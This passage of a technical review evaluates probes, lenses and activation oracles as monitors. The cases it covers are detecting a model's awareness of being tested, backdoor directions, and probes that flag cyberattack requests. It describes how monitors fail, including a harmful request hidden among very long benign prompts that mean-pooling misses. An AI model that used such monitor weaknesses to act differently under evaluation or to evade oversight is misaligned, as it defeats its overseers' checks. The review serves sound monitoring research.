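- EvalAwareBench contains harmful requests with various cues that suggest a test (11.7%).
- Triggers contains harmful tasks with placeholders that hint at a test environment (4.8%).

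Each prompt's label comes from a single answer. Donnelly and colleagues justify this by showing that the share of answers with § barely changed over eight runs on about 200 prompts per benchmark. But the share could stay the same even if § appeared for different prompts in each run. If every BBH prompt had the same 63% chance of getting §, the share would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points between runs. The observed figure was 1.1, so most BBH prompts must get § nearly always or nearly never. For EvalAwareBench, the same calculation gives 2.3 points, and the observed figure was 1.9. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, but much of the variation in the EvalAwareBench label may be chance, which no readout could predict.

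### Four readouts and seven ways to combine them

The table below compares four readouts at the last token before the model starts to reason. All four come from the original Qwen model, so none had information about what § means.

- **TH-16** is a difference-in-means direction from 16 framing pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".
- **EA-MM** is a difference-in-means direction from the original model's reasoning. It compares the activation just before a sentence that mentions a test or an evaluation with the activation just before an ordinary sentence.
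- **The J-lens with the extended word list** compares the probability of words such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "deployment", "customer" and "real".
- **The activation oracle** is a copy of the original model with some extra trained weights, called an adapter. The researcher inserts a recorded activation into the copy's first layer and asks a question in plain English, here whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The readout's score is the difference between the output scores of those two words.

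The first four rows are AUROCs from Donnelly and colleagues, and the rows below combine them.

| | TH-16 | EA-MM | J-lens, extended list | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | **0.717** | 0.632 |
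| Mean | 0.586 | 0.671 | **0.693** | 0.624 |
| Mean, weighted by number of prompts | 0.702 | **0.729** | 0.715 | 0.650 |
| Lowest | 0.443 | 0.512 | 0.516 | **0.517** |
| Highest | **0.931** | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.716 |
| Median without BBH | 0.477 | 0.527 | **0.657** | 0.562 |
| Mean without BBH | 0.471 | 0.611 | **0.665** | 0.594 |

Each of the four readouts ranks first under at least one rule. The J-lens has the highest median and mean. EA-MM leads when benchmarks are weighted by size, because BBH has about half of the 12,896 prompts in the four collections. The oracle has the best worst-case score, but only by 0.001, and the 95% confidence intervals on Triggers are more than 0.1 wide.

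The score of 0.931 on BBH raises the mean of TH-16 from 0.471 to 0.586 but hardly affects the median, which is the average of the middle two of the four scores. This score is also the least informative one in the table. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and Donnelly and colleagues found that this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A readout can therefore do well on BBH by responding to anything that differs between the two kinds of prompt.

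The effect is clearest at the first token of the user's message. The model has not yet processed the rest of the message, so the activation there depends only on that token and the fixed text before it. A readout therefore gives nearly every BBH prompt one of two scores, and its AUROC must be close to either 0.97 or 0.03, depending on which first word scores higher. EA-MM and the extended word list reached 0.979 and 0.975 at this token, and another J-lens word list got 0.022.

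Without BBH, the J-lens still ranks first. EA-MM ranks above the oracle by mean, because of its 0.794 on WildChat, but below it by median. The J-lens's lead over EA-MM comes mainly from EvalAwareBench, where the J-lens scores 0.657 and EA-MM is near chance. The confidence intervals of the J-lens and EA-MM overlap on WildChat, and those of all four readouts include 0.5 on Triggers.

### How much of a high score is luck

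Donnelly and colleagues tested every readout at 11 extraction points, which gives 110 medians for the probes, 242 for the J-lens and 198 for the oracle. The highest of so many medians would be well above 0.5 even if none of the readouts contained any information.

The highest median for any probe is 0.687, from a direction meant to detect remarks about the user's intent. It occurs at the first token of the user's message, where the BBH problem is worst. Donnelly and colleagues reasonably focus on the token just before the reasoning, but they used the same labels to identify that token as the strongest point.

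To show what chance could produce, they put 12 neutral directions through the same layer selection. At the token before the reasoning, these directions scored 0.523 on average, and their 95th percentile was 0.692, above EA-MM's 0.661. This is a somewhat strict test of EA-MM, because they calculated the percentile separately for each benchmark and then took the median of the four, and a single neutral direction would rarely score that high on several benchmarks at once.

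The J-lens's score of 0.717 is above this level, but it is the best score among 22 readouts. If 22 uninformative readouts varied independently and as widely as the neutral directions, the best would score about 0.72. The best score expected by chance is actually lower, because many of the 22 readouts share words and a median over four benchmarks varies less than a score on one. Still, the J-lens's lead needs to be confirmed on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the readout.

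Donnelly and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on the oracle's score by switching off its adapter. This leaves the original model, which has had no training in reading activations. The readout that had an AUROC of 0.632 with the adapter had one of 0.362 without it, an apparent gain of 0.27. But when they also chose the best of the 18 readouts for the original model, it reached 0.580, which shrinks the gain to about 0.05. Flipping the sign of the original model's 0.362 readout also gives 0.638, slightly better than the trained oracle.

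### Two word lists for one lens

The 22 J-lens readouts use the same lens and layers, and differ only in which words they use and how they compare them. The one closest to Anthropic's original method looks for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts a control group of 100 unrelated words, such as "bicycle" and "kettle". Its median AUROC was 0.531, compared with 0.717 for the extended list.

| Benchmark | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Extended list |
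|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

This gap of 0.186 is larger than the gap between the extended list and EA-MM. The J-lens does worse than the best probe when tested with only Anthropic's words, but better when tested with the extended list.

This is likely because the words match different kinds of recognition. The sign mostly follows exam-like questions, so "exam" and "graded" suit it better than "fictional". The shorter list does better in other places, such as halfway through the model's reasoning on EvalAwareBench, where it scored 0.668 and the extended list 0.525. Perhaps the model considers whether a scenario is invented only after it starts reasoning about it. But this is one result among many, and Donnelly and colleagues did not test the explanation.

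### Two ways to fit the same sentences

Six of the ten probes form three pairs, with both probes in a pair fitted to the same sentences from the original model's reasoning. One probe in each pair uses difference-in-means, and the other is a trained softmax classifier, which with two classes is a form of logistic regression. The table gives their median AUROC at the token before the reasoning.

| Remarks in the fitting sentences | Training sentences | Difference-in-means | Trained classifier | Layers used |
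|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like question | 1,450 | 0.642 | 0.477 | 57 and 48 |
| User's intent to test | 156 | 0.519 | 0.542 | 51 and 51 |
| Either | 1,606 | 0.661 | 0.635 | 51 and 52 |

Difference-in-means performs best in two of the three pairs, by a wide margin in one. This agrees with earlier studies, where it did well on shifted data. The shift here is large because the fitting activations come from the middle of the original model's reasoning, while the test activations come from a fine-tuned model that hasn't started to reason.

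However, the difference in layers may also explain the gap. Donnelly and colleagues chose each probe's layer separately, using labels from the original model. When the two probes in a pair use the same layer or neighbouring ones, their scores differ by less than 0.03, and each kind scores higher once. The only large gap, 0.165, is between probes nine layers apart. Scoring both probes at both layers would show how much of that gap comes from the fitting method.

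The probes built from framing pairs did worse than most of the probes fitted to reasoning. The framing-pair probes had medians from 0.445 to 0.555, and all four were below 0.5 on WildChat. A prompt that announces an evaluation may affect the model's activations quite differently from one that looks like an exam question.

### Why the verdict was negative

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is a reliable detector, and the results support this conclusion. Even with the best result on realistic data, the J-lens's 0.821 on WildChat, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only about half of the prompts that get the sign, assuming the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. In 2,000 conversations, that threshold would flag about 150 correctly and 170 wrongly.

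The extended list also did poorly on benchmarks outside the main four. The model prints the sign most often on the exam-style questions of MMLU and TruthfulQA, but fewer answers contain it without a system prompt, so an AUROC can be calculated. The extended list's AUROC was 0.530 on MMLU and 0.566 on TruthfulQA.

The failure has several possible causes. When the readouts are applied, the model may not yet have computed whether it is in a test. Fine-tuning may have moved the relevant information to other directions, so readouts built on the original model miss it. The label is also partly random. A probe fitted to the sign would show how much information the activations hold, but it might detect the plan to print § instead of the recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately kept all their methods blind to the sign.

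A direction can have a low AUROC and still have something to do with the sign. TH-16 was close to chance as a detector on EvalAwareBench and Triggers, which are related to HarmBench, but it was the most effective direction for steering. Adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with § from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%.

A lens can do better with other labels, such as whether a model's answer is wrong. *U-Space* predicts this by using the J-lens to compare words for doubt with words for certainty. Braun, Loose and colleagues report that their score beat established baselines on four benchmarks with three reasoning models, and transferred more reliably than methods trained on labelled answers. But they multiply the lens score by the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible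 next words. The result therefore supports the combination rather than the lens alone.

### Comparing one lens with another

To compare lenses, researchers need a word that a good lens should show. They often choose an intermediate step that the model needs but never prints. Anthropic's case for the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies on such prompts, on which the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. This is a fair test of a tool for finding hidden steps, but a poor test of one for predicting the model's output.

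In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens, registering their hypotheses and layers before the test. A language model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", where the unspoken intermediate step is Spain. Several scripted participants then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Ni and Zou read the activation just before the second answer and measured how often each lens placed the intermediate step among its top 100 words, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated entity.

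Among models that gave in to the majority, the J-lens scored 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B-it. The logit lens scored 0.06, 0.00 and 0.05 on the same activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the J-lens scored 0.03.

These gaps depend partly on the cut-off at 100 words. If the J-lens ranks "Spain" 90th and the logit lens ranks it 110th, the J-lens gets full credit and the logit lens gets none. When Ni and Zou used the ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens also placed the hidden step above the unrelated entity, about as strongly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more strongly in Gemma. The cut-off is reasonable for someone who reads only the top of the list, but the J-lens has no clear advantage in those two models for someone who uses the whole ranking as a score.

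For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had beaten the logit lens on separate development data. The Gemma result is more convincing because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted that the J-lens would not win. The two lenses were nearly equal when Gemma answered alone, at 0.82 and 0.78, and the large gap appeared only when it gave in.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They subtracted the weights of the original Qwen3.5-4B from those of a version with a backdoor, extracted the main directions of the difference at each layer, and used several lenses to turn these directions into words. A good lens should place a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top of its list. The directions come from weights instead of recorded activations, but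 each lens decodes the same directions.

The J-lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the layers into one list, the J-lens rarely did better, because it ranked the same irrelevant words high at many layers. For example, if the J-lens ranks the target 30th at every layer, always behind the same 29 words, the target is still 30th after averaging. If the logit lens ranks it 60th at every layer, but behind different words each time, averaging pushes those words down and the target can come first.

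The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings, even with the layers combined, and ranked a target word among its top ten in 11 of them. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the lenses to differences between the two models' average activations, both the J-lens and the J++-lens gave mixed results, so the best lens for one kind of direction may not be the best for another.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary result that the J++-lens shows intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They fitted the J++-lens's weights on tasks with known intermediate steps, so it has an advantage on tasks of that kind. The backdoor study is a more independent test because its target words were unrelated to the fitting tasks.

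Shared benchmarks could make such comparisons easier. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many logit lens variants, recommends WorkspaceBench, which tests lenses meant to read the concepts a model can report and reason with. Its description of what such a lens should do is worth reading before any scores, since a lens that predicts the next word well may still miss those concepts.

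Extra training doesn't guarantee a better lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on the activations that language models compute for parts of an image, measuring the percentage for which each lens gave an interpretable result. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens in one combination of language model and image encoder, and lower in the other three.

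A lens can also fail because it is fitted to the wrong target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, a J-lens fitted to the final state listed only punctuation during the first three loops. The effect of a small change died out between loops, so the lens could not connect the early activations to the final ones. The researchers solved this by fitting lenses to nearer targets. Anyone who used only the original lens in a comparison could have mistaken a problem with the target for a lack of information in the model.

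### The J-lens on GPT-2

The J-lens's clearest defeat was in the replication attempt on GPT-2, which used 60 new prompts and measured how high each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next word. In the small model, the J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers. In the medium model, the J-lens won at one layer of 23, where the median ranks were 221 and 220.

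This measure suits the logit lens. According to Barez and colleagues, the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate the next token, whereas the J-lens describes how an activation influences the model's outputs. A J-lens list could correctly rank an intermediate concept first and still be marked wrong here. The replication therefore also scored the lenses on the tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to the purpose of the J-lens. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens gave these tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, or roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 to 7.3 units over the five positions. Badly scaled scores can worsen a lens's log-probabilities even if its ranking is good, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

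Rank measures can also make a lens look moderately good even if it ignores the activation. Suppose the 200 most common tokens make up half of all text. A lens that always lists tokens from most to least common would then give the correct next token a median rank of about 200 in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Something similar happened in the replication when its author kept only the largest 1% of entries in the J-lens matrix. The J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be extremely large.

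Word frequency also affects both lenses through GPT-2's output step, which adds a constant to each token's score regardless of the activation. These constants correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency. Removing them changed the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random order would give about 25,000, so the J-lens had ranked better than random there only because of the constants. It still lost at every layer without them, so word frequency distorts the size of the gap but doesn't explain the result.

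The small fitting set is probably not the explanation either. The first version of the lens was fitted on 30 sequences, whereas Anthropic used a thousand prompts, but refitting it on 150 sequences changed almost nothing. Ni and Zou fitted their Gemma lens on only 100 sequences, and in the models that gave in, it found the hidden step far more often than the logit lens.

The choice of model matters more. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so a correction has little to improve. GPT-2 may also be too old to have many concepts of the kind the J-lens is meant to find, because *small models have a global workspace* argues that having them depends on modern pretraining rather than size.

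The replication is therefore good evidence against using the J-lens to predict GPT-2's next words. It is much weaker evidence about hidden intermediate steps, because the test didn't include any. A direct test would apply both lenses to a small modern model and to GPT-2 as they answer questions with a known intermediate step, and compare how often each lens lists that step.

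## Combining scores over tokens and layers

A readout gives a score for every token at every layer. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers, that makes 80,000 scores, which a monitor has to reduce to one to decide whether to flag the conversation. The rule for reducing them can affect which readout performs better. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, switching from the average over tokens to the last token changed whether logistic regression or difference-in-means did better on new data.

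### Rules for combining tokens

Suppose a readout gives the four tokens of text A the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives every token of text B a score of 0.5. Taking the maximum over tokens ranks A higher (0.9 to 0.5), while taking the mean ranks B higher (0.5 to 0.3).

Taking the maximum score over tokens suits a property that one word or phrase can establish, such as a password in an otherwise ordinary email. When the evidence runs through the whole text, as with topic or tone, the mean is a better fit. Using only the last token's score suits a property that the model has worked out by the end, since the activation there can draw on everything before it. A compromise between the mean and the maximum is to average scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average.

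McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also define a softmax-weighted average, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j a_j s_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\varphi}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\varphi}}$$

Here *s* is a token's score and φ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, all tokens get equal weight and the result is the mean score. At a very low temperature, the highest-scoring token gets all the weight and the result is the maximum score.

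Attention-weighted pooling, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, introduced for probes, learns two directions. One direction, *v*, gives each token its score, and the other, *q*, decides how much that score counts:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot h_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}}$$

This suits texts in which the relevant tokens can be recognised by some feature other than the property itself. But it can put the weight on the wrong tokens. In one message that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" had a high score for danger, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as harmless.

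Because all four scores in text B are equal, every rule gives it 0.5, and only the result for text A changes:

| Rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention, with 71% of the weight on the first token | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
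| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The order of operations also matters. A researcher can score each token and then combine the scores, or combine the activations and then score the result. With a linear readout, both orders give the same score for the mean but can give different scores for the maximum. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the direction is (1, −1), the token scores are 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives the activation (1, 1), which scores 0. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this entry-by-entry maximum works poorly on ordinary activations, as one would expect if individual entries have no particular meaning.

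### No rule wins everywhere

McKenzie and colleagues fitted probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. They trained probes with six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B activations from about 8,000 artificial messages, then tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did consistently badly. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The maximum and the sliding window did nearly as well as the best rules on a set of doctor-patient dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to judge the stakes. But that set has only 86 examples, so the similar scores are weak evidence.

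The later experiments use attention because it had the highest mean AUROC on the development data. Softmax did slightly better on the test data. With few training examples, the plain mean performed best, probably because it requires learning only one direction.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a different conclusion about the last token. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Reading the last token worked better than taking the entry-by-entry maximum across tokens, and much better than averaging activations after rescaling them to the same length. They suspect that, for film reviews, the model has gathered most of the sentiment in the last token and the other tokens mainly add noise. The two studies differ in model, data and the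 details of averaging, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

Tillman and Mossing also made the last token more informative by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and reading the activation at the end of the question. This helped most when labelled examples were scarce. The method requires running the model again on the passage, whereas an ordinary probe uses activations the model has already computed.

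If one method in a comparison uses a weak pooling rule, the other can look better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. When both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens and the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the comparison allowed last-token or pooled versions of both, with attention pooling for the ordinary probes, the figure fell to 8.7%, so much of the autoencoder's apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

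### Two linear probes with very different scores

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To see whether their findings held elsewhere, they also tested the probes on 12 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, with activations from Gemma-2-9B. They fitted each probe from 100 random starting points. The median AUROCs were:

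| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention, default pooling | 0.975 |
| Attention, MultiMax pooling | 0.969 |
| Logistic regression, from Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.944 |
| Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe | 0.814 |

MultiMax learns several directions, takes the highest token score for each, and adds these scores. Both attention probes first pass every activation through a small neural network, so their lead of about 0.03 over logistic regression reflects a more flexible readout as well as a different pooling rule.

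The gap of 0.13 between the last two rows is more surprising, because both are linear classifiers on the same model. The main differences are that Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token and tuned the penalty on validation data, while Kramár and colleagues averaged over all tokens and used training settings they had designed for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Kramár and colleagues attribute the low score to those settings and use the older logistic regression as their linear baseline.

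The results for individual datasets suggest that pooling played a part as well:

| Dataset | Attention | Logistic regression, last token | Linear probe, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| News: technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
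| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News: entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Short description | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averaging probe does about as well as logistic regression on news topics, which are indicated by words throughout an article. It does much worse than logistic regression on the ethics datasets and TruthfulQA, where the label depends on how the parts of a text relate, which the model can compute only near the end. This explanation isn't conclusive, because poor training settings may also reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Tuning the averaging probe properly would distinguish the two explanations.

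The median exaggerates the gap. The nine scores of the averaging probe fall into two groups, five of them at 0.81 or below and four at 0.97 or above, and the median is the top score of the lower group. If one ethics dataset were another news topic with a score of 0.97, the median would jump from 0.81 to 0.97. The means over the nine datasets are 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.85 for the averaging probe. (The medians for these nine datasets, from 0.983 for attention to 0.815 for the linear probe, differ slightly from those that Kramár and colleagues give for all 12, but the order is the same.)

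### Long inputs

The main problem for the Gemini probes was length. A user can hide a harmful request among several software repositories, and the benign long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues fitted most of their probes only to short prompts, and they set the thresholds on short prompts too. The results on long ones were:

| Pooling rule | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
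|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, fitted with attention pooling | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, fitted with MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention average in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, fitted to long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because it dilutes the scores of a short attack in a long prompt. If a 100-token attack raises the score of each of its tokens by 10, the mean over 900,000 tokens rises by only about 0.001. Attention has a milder version of the same problem. For the attack to receive half of the total weight, each of its tokens needs 9 times the weight of an ordinary token in a 1,000-token prompt, and about 9,000 times in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues say attention flags too much on long inputs, but in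 their results it flagged no benign prompts and missed most of the attacks.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Suppose the scores of benign tokens are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the threshold is 4. About 3% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens will contain a score above the threshold, but nearly all of those with 900,000 tokens will. The scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which slows this increase but does not stop it. Adding more maxima can produce more false positives. A version of MultiMax with 20 directions flagged 82% of benign long prompts, although the results for MultiMax varied a lot between starting points.

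Averaging within a short window reduces both problems. Text outside the window can't dilute the attack, and a single odd token usually has less effect on an average than on a maximum. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages this way for their further experiments. Two other probes fitted only to short prompts had a slightly lower overall error on the test data, at 2.50% and 2.53% against 2.64%, but these differences could easily be due to chance. An attention probe fitted to long prompts worked about as well, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

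Taking the maximum score over tokens can separate two classes by text length alone. Suppose that all scores are noise, every positive text has 1,000 tokens and every negative text has 100. In a pair of one positive and one negative text, the highest of the 1,100 scores is equally likely to come from any token, so it belongs to the positive text 1,000 times out of 1,100. The AUROC is therefore 0.91, although the scores contain no information about the property. Taking the mean instead would give an AUROC of 0.5.

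### Choosing one layer

The simplest approach is to fix one layer in advance, as *U-Space* does by reading every model's activations two-thirds of the way through. The test scores then don't influence the choice, but the layer may be a poor one for the property being measured.

Choosing the layer on validation data adapts it to the task without using the test labels. McKenzie and colleagues selected layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on their artificial messages, repeatedly fitting a probe to four fifths of the messages and scoring it on the rest. In a later run, layer 30 scored slightly higher. A difference of one layer hardly matters, but the best layer for artificial messages may not be the best for real conversations. They also chose the layer using an early probe design, and other pooling rules might work better at other layers.

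Some researchers instead report the layer with the best test score. Tillman and Mossing tried several layers, found that the one at 75% depth was roughly the best, and used it in all their other experiments. They describe training and test sets but no validation set, so the test examples probably influenced their choice of layer.

As with Donnelly and colleagues' many readouts, the best of several test scores is partly luck. For a readout that has nothing to do with the labels, AUROC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation with *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative cases is

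$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 200 positive and 200 negative cases, the AUROC of an uninformative readout has a standard deviation of √(401/480,000), or about 0.029. A single layer therefore exceeds 0.557 by luck about 2.5% of the time. With 28 independent layers, at least one exceeds it about half the time, and the highest AUROC averages about 0.56. If the researcher may also reverse the sign of a readout that ranks the cases backwards, the highest AUROC averages about 0.57. Trying six pooling rules at each layer would give 168 candidates, and if these were also independent, the best would average about 0.58 without any reversal.

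Scores from real layers are correlated because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If the chance deviations of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the highest of 28 AUROCs would average only about 0.53. Researchers can measure the actual inflation by shuffling the test labels many times and repeating the whole selection each time, which preserves the correlations between layers.

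This bias comes from using the labels to choose a layer. Taking each text's highest score over layers does not cause it, because the same rule applies to positive and negative texts, so the chance AUROC stays at 0.5. The bias does affect comparisons between models when each model's statistic is a maximum over layers, as in one study of framing pairs, because a model with more layers has more chances to reach a high value.

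### Averaging over depth

An average over all layers requires no choice of layer and produces only one score per text, so its chance AUROC stays at 0.5 with the same standard deviation of 0.029. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that averaging works well. The study fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer of six models to tell true statements from false ones. Each probe read the output of one attention head, a part of the layer's attention step, at the last token of the prompt. The study compared three ways of using the same probes: taking the score from the single layer that best separated the training examples, averaging the scores equally over all layers, and summing them with learned weights.

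| Dataset | Best layer on training data | Average over depth | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 0.883 |

These are means over the six models. The average beat the selected layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. Unstable layer selection could be part of the reason. On HELM, the five train-test splits led to five different layers in Qwen2.5-7B. But in Llama-3.1-8B all five led to the same layer, and the average still scored 0.032 higher. However, Guo and colleagues chose the layer on the same examples they used to fit the probes, which can favour a layer where the probe has merely memorised them. Separate validation data might have led to a better layer.

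Averaging helps because the layers make partly different errors. If *m* layers separate the classes equally well and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the separation, measured in standard deviations, by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a 5% improvement in separation for two layers, 10% for eight and 11% for 28. Guo and colleagues measured an average increase of 11%, from 1.90 to 2.11 standard deviations. As in the formula, most of the possible gain came from the first few layers added. AUROC was higher with eight evenly spaced layers than with two in all nine combinations tested, and using every layer was at least as good as using eight.

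Learning the weights added almost nothing. These weights are the whitened difference-in-means applied to a list of layer scores instead of an activation, and they have the same weakness when data are scarce, because 28 layers require estimates of 406 variances and covariances. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the weighted sum did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.092. Adding a penalty kept the shortfall below 0.006, but this is a best case because they chose the penalty that did best on the held-out data. A study of harm monitors also separates the benefit of averaging layers from that of learning weights.

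The gain from averaging may be smaller for probes on the residual stream, because the stream already contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added. An attention head's output contains only what that head computes at one layer. When Guo and colleagues averaged over residual-stream probes instead, AUROC on HELM rose by another 0.02 or so in five models, which suggests that the outputs of single heads lacked some useful information.

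Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Guo and colleagues averaged log-odds, which logistic regression puts on roughly the same scale at every layer. A probe at an uninformative layer tends to give log-odds near zero, so it has little influence on the average. Raw difference-in-means scores aren't on a common scale, because they grow with the size of the activations. If the scores at one layer have a standard deviation of 1 and those at another have a standard deviation of 100, their average ranks texts almost exactly as the second layer's scores would alone. Dividing each layer's scores by their standard deviation on the training data prevents this, but it gives an uninformative layer as much weight as an informative one.

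## Metrics and baselines that change the verdict

Once every text has a single score, a researcher still has to choose a metric and a baseline. Either choice can change the conclusion even though the scores stay the same. For example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 may catch none of the cases it was built for, and a model that gets 50% of its answers right may still rank those answers well.

### A model that always says yes

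*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 logic problems. Each prompt lists premises and a conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows. Half of the conclusions are valid, and the rest differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a switch between "is" and "is not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

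A logistic-regression probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in fitting. AUROC measures ranking, so comparing this score with the model's thresholded YES/NO decisions can overstate how much information the activations hold that the output doesn't show. The model's output also gives a ranking through its margin, the output score of YES minus that of NO. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so the probe's advantage in ranking was only 0.076 (before rounding).

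The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The new threshold, about 2.93, raised accuracy to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. If the margins in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% at best, so the new threshold does about as well as that ranking allows. The probe's accuracy was 90%, so the new threshold cuts its lead from 40 percentage points to 9.

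| | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

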